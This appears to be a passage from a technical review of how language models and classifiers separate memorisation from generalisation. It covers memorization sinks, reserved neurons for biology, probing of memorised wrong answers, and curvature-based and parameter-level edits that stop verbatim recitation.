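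They also prove a lower bound on the resulting error in a simplified linear model. The bound is proportional to $N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $N$ is the number of steps since the memorisation neurons last changed. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the bound rises for about 100 steps, then falls towards zero. The theorem therefore explains how co-adaptation starts, but not why the damage kept growing over a long training run.

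### Shared neurons and reserved neurons

Their alternative, called memorization sinks, resembles the example-tied dropout that Maini and colleagues used on images. In the 344-million-parameter model, 70% of the feed-forward neurons are shared and learn from every story. The other 30% form a pool. Each story has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time that story appears. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

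The method relies on how the shared neurons change between repetitions of a story. Training on other stories reinforces what those stories have in common with it but partly overwrites its details. The story's reserved neurons keep those details because they are off for most other stories, so training puts less pressure on the shared neurons to relearn them. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on any particular part of the pool, because the active part changes from story to story.

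Without its pool, the model had about the same validation loss as one trained normally on the same data, and a lower loss than one trained without the repeated stories, so it had learned from the repetitions. Removing the pool removed a substantial part of the memorisation, but not all of it. The model's loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, compared with almost zero after ordinary training.

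Larger models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text, gave similar results. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories. Validation loss was comparable to or better than that of a model that saw each story only once.

The method requires knowing which training passages are copies of one another. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well when 50% did. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories.

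Sending data to separate weights can work better when the target is a whole topic. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. They switched that part off for articles labelled as other topics, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. This avoids the co-adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues found. Articles without a confident label updated the whole model.

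Deleting the reserved part removed more biology knowledge than filtering out biology articles did, at the same loss on other topics. The method required about 6% more computation. Restoring the lost performance took further training on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. But the deleted part contained general principles of biology as well as individual facts, so the experiment separated biology from other topics without separating learning from memorising.

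### Recalling a wrong answer through the right calculation

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied how the two functions interact by training small transformers on reasoning problems, 5% of which had wrong answers. One task was adding four-digit numbers, and the other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question of this type, the model must first identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. It could repeat a memorised wrong answer without identifying Drew.

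The models first gave the correct answers to the mislabelled problems and later switched to the wrong ones. Traces of the correct answers remained inside the network. In the addition model, applying the output layer to the activations of layer 2 gave the correct leading digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At layer 3, it gave the memorised digit for almost all of them.

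To test whether the wrong answers depended on the correct calculation, Du and colleagues removed the intermediate person, Drew, from the activations. They trained linear probes to identify this person, deleted the directions the probes used, and repeated this until a probe succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. For comparison, they also removed a random direction or the average direction of all the intermediate people.

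Removing the intermediate person, Drew, substantially lowered the probability of the memorised wrong answer, especially at layer 2. It lowered the probability of the correct answer to new questions even more. The model therefore used Drew to recall the memorised answer, even though that answer did not require him.

But the controls may have been too mild. Each apparently removed only one of the 256 dimensions, whereas a probe that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 20 directions, and the researchers sometimes repeated the procedure. Deleting the same number of random directions would show how much of the damage came from losing Drew in particular.

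Other results support the same conclusion. The components that the model needed for new questions were largely a subset of those it needed for memorised answers. Disabling an important attention head usually harmed new answers more than memorised ones, which suggests that the model recalls a wrong answer from several cues at once. In the addition model, one neuron's activation on 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18 as the model memorised the wrong answer 6108, while its responses to other sums kept their general pattern.

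Du and colleagues replaced the activations of the later feed-forward layers with those from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it had memorised the wrong answers. Recall of the wrong answers fell sharply, and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. This has little value as a way to remove memorised answers, since anyone with the earlier checkpoint could use that instead. But it shows that small changes to existing neurons can store wrong answers without destroying the rule.

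### Removing directions of low curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a trained language model without using an earlier checkpoint. Curvature measures how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Like the Fisher projection of the ResNet-20, the method keeps directions that matter for many examples and removes those along which the loss appears flat on average.

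For a weight matrix $W$, the method approximates the average curvature from two smaller matrices. $A$ describes how the inputs to $W$ vary together, and $G$ describes how the gradients at its output do. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the edited matrix is

$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\,u_i v_j^\top.$$

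The set $S$ contains the pairs with the largest products $\lambda_i\mu_j$, up to a chosen share of their total.

Merullo and colleagues applied this edit to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and kept 60% of the total curvature. The share of memorised training passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to delete, lowered the share to 6.0% for the passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations.

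The edit also harmed some of the model's abilities:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming the chief executives of companies but changed little for common facts, such as a country's largest city. A rare fact may be useful and still depend on weights that the model uses for few texts, which is the same difficulty as with rare images. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84.

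Curvature may not have been essential for the language model. Merullo and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, which requires no data, to delete the smallest components of the weight matrices. This reduced exact recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, with a slightly lower perplexity of 22.49. Some of the resulting text was odd, but the two methods performed about equally on these measures.

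Curvature made more difference in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and classified 66.5% of the mislabelled images correctly. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, nearly halfway to the 77.2% of a network trained without wrong labels. An edit based on singular values raised it only to 67.8%.

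Neither method needs a list of memorised examples to calculate the edit, but the researchers used such examples to choose which layers to edit. They also expect that further training could bring memorised text back. *CrispEdit* (2026) instead uses low-curvature directions to add new information, because changes there should interfere least with the model's general abilities.

### A small set of parameters

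A much smaller edit can also stop recitation. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They estimated how much the changes to each parameter from training on a passage had lowered the loss on that passage. In the model with a billion parameters, setting the top 0.002% of parameters by this measure to zero stopped it from reciting the memorised passages in the sample. The loss on passages it had not memorised rose by less than 0.1, an increase in perplexity of at most about 11%.

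This does not show that these parameters contain the passages. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head had the same effect. One head is more likely to be part of a shared route for recall than to store every passage, and blocking that route could leave the stored text in place. The researchers also tested the edit on the passages they had used to choose the parameters, and its effects on other abilities remain unclear.

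In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) changed neuron activations as the model ran instead of editing its weights. They trained models to sometimes give a correct answer and sometimes a memorised one. In one task, a story implies that Vicky is crimson, but the training data associated Vicky with other colours. In the other, sums containing certain pairs of numbers had an arbitrary code as their answer.

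The researchers collected pairs of almost identical inputs on which a model behaved differently, and found the neurons whose activations differed most consistently. They then shifted these neurons' activations towards the other behaviour. The table shows how often the model's behaviour switched.

| Model and task | Memorised to correct | Correct to memorised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
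| GPT-2, addition | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, addition | 92.3% | 66.7% |

When Huang and colleagues steered a model towards memorised answers, between 18% and 33% of the outputs matched neither the memorised answer nor the alternative. When they shifted randomly chosen neurons as a control, none of the outputs matched either answer. This control was probably too disruptive, because its random shifts ranged up to the largest shift in the real intervention. A fairer control would apply shifts of the same sizes as those in the real intervention to other neurons.

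In Llama, neurons chosen on one task transferred only partly to the other. Neurons from the addition task switched 65.9% of memorised colours to correct ones, the same share as the colour task's own neurons, but only 22.8% of correct colours to memorised ones. Neurons from the colour task switched only 15.4% of memorised sums to correct ones and 9.3% of correct sums to memorised ones. The study did not measure the effect on general abilities. The results therefore show that some neurons can influence which answer a model gives, but not that models have general-purpose neurons for memorising.

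### During training or afterwards

Separation does not have to be built in during training to stop a model from reciting most memorised passages, because later edits can do this. Removing the memorised content without losing useful knowledge is harder. The curvature edit weakened arithmetic and recall of rare facts, and the much smaller edit to Pythia may have blocked recall without removing the content.

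When the separation is built in, researchers know which neurons to delete. But memorization sinks have so far removed only part of the memorisation, and they need a record of repeated passages from the start. Ghosal and colleagues compared them with two ways of deleting neurons, but not with a curvature edit, which can remove part of what a neuron does. Applying that edit to their ordinary model with repeated stories would test whether the content was inseparable or just could not be removed by deleting whole neurons. Briefly retraining both models on related text would then show whether the stories were gone or only harder to retrieve.

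### What carries over to two-layer classifiers

The language model results support a central claim of the two-layer theory, that updates from many examples add up along shared features while details of single examples get less reinforcement. Memorization sinks depend on this difference. Du and colleagues' models also learned the rule before the wrong answers, as in the theorem on flipped labels. The order was less clear in Pythia. By step 10,000, when basic grammar scores first levelled off, the billion-parameter model already correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would later recite.

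The assumption that noise vectors are nearly at right angles fits some passages better than others. For memorised passages that occurred at most five times in Pythia's training data, updates from other text were on average almost neutral, as the assumption implies. For passages that occurred more often, updates from other text tended to undo the memorisation. Eichin and colleagues suggest that these passages need repetition because the model keeps partly forgetting them. In the two-patch model, by contrast, the noise coefficients that help fit an example never shrink.

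The intermediate person in *Reason to Rote*, Drew, poses a more basic problem for the two-layer theory. In that theory, the signal in a mislabelled example opposes the wrong label, so removing the signal should make the wrong label easier to reproduce. Removing Drew made the wrong answer harder to reproduce. A deep network can use the result of one layer as a cue for recall in the next, but the theory's model has only a single layer of filters and a fixed sum, so it has no such intermediate result. The theorems can therefore describe competition between signal and noise, but not memorisation that depends on what the network has learned.
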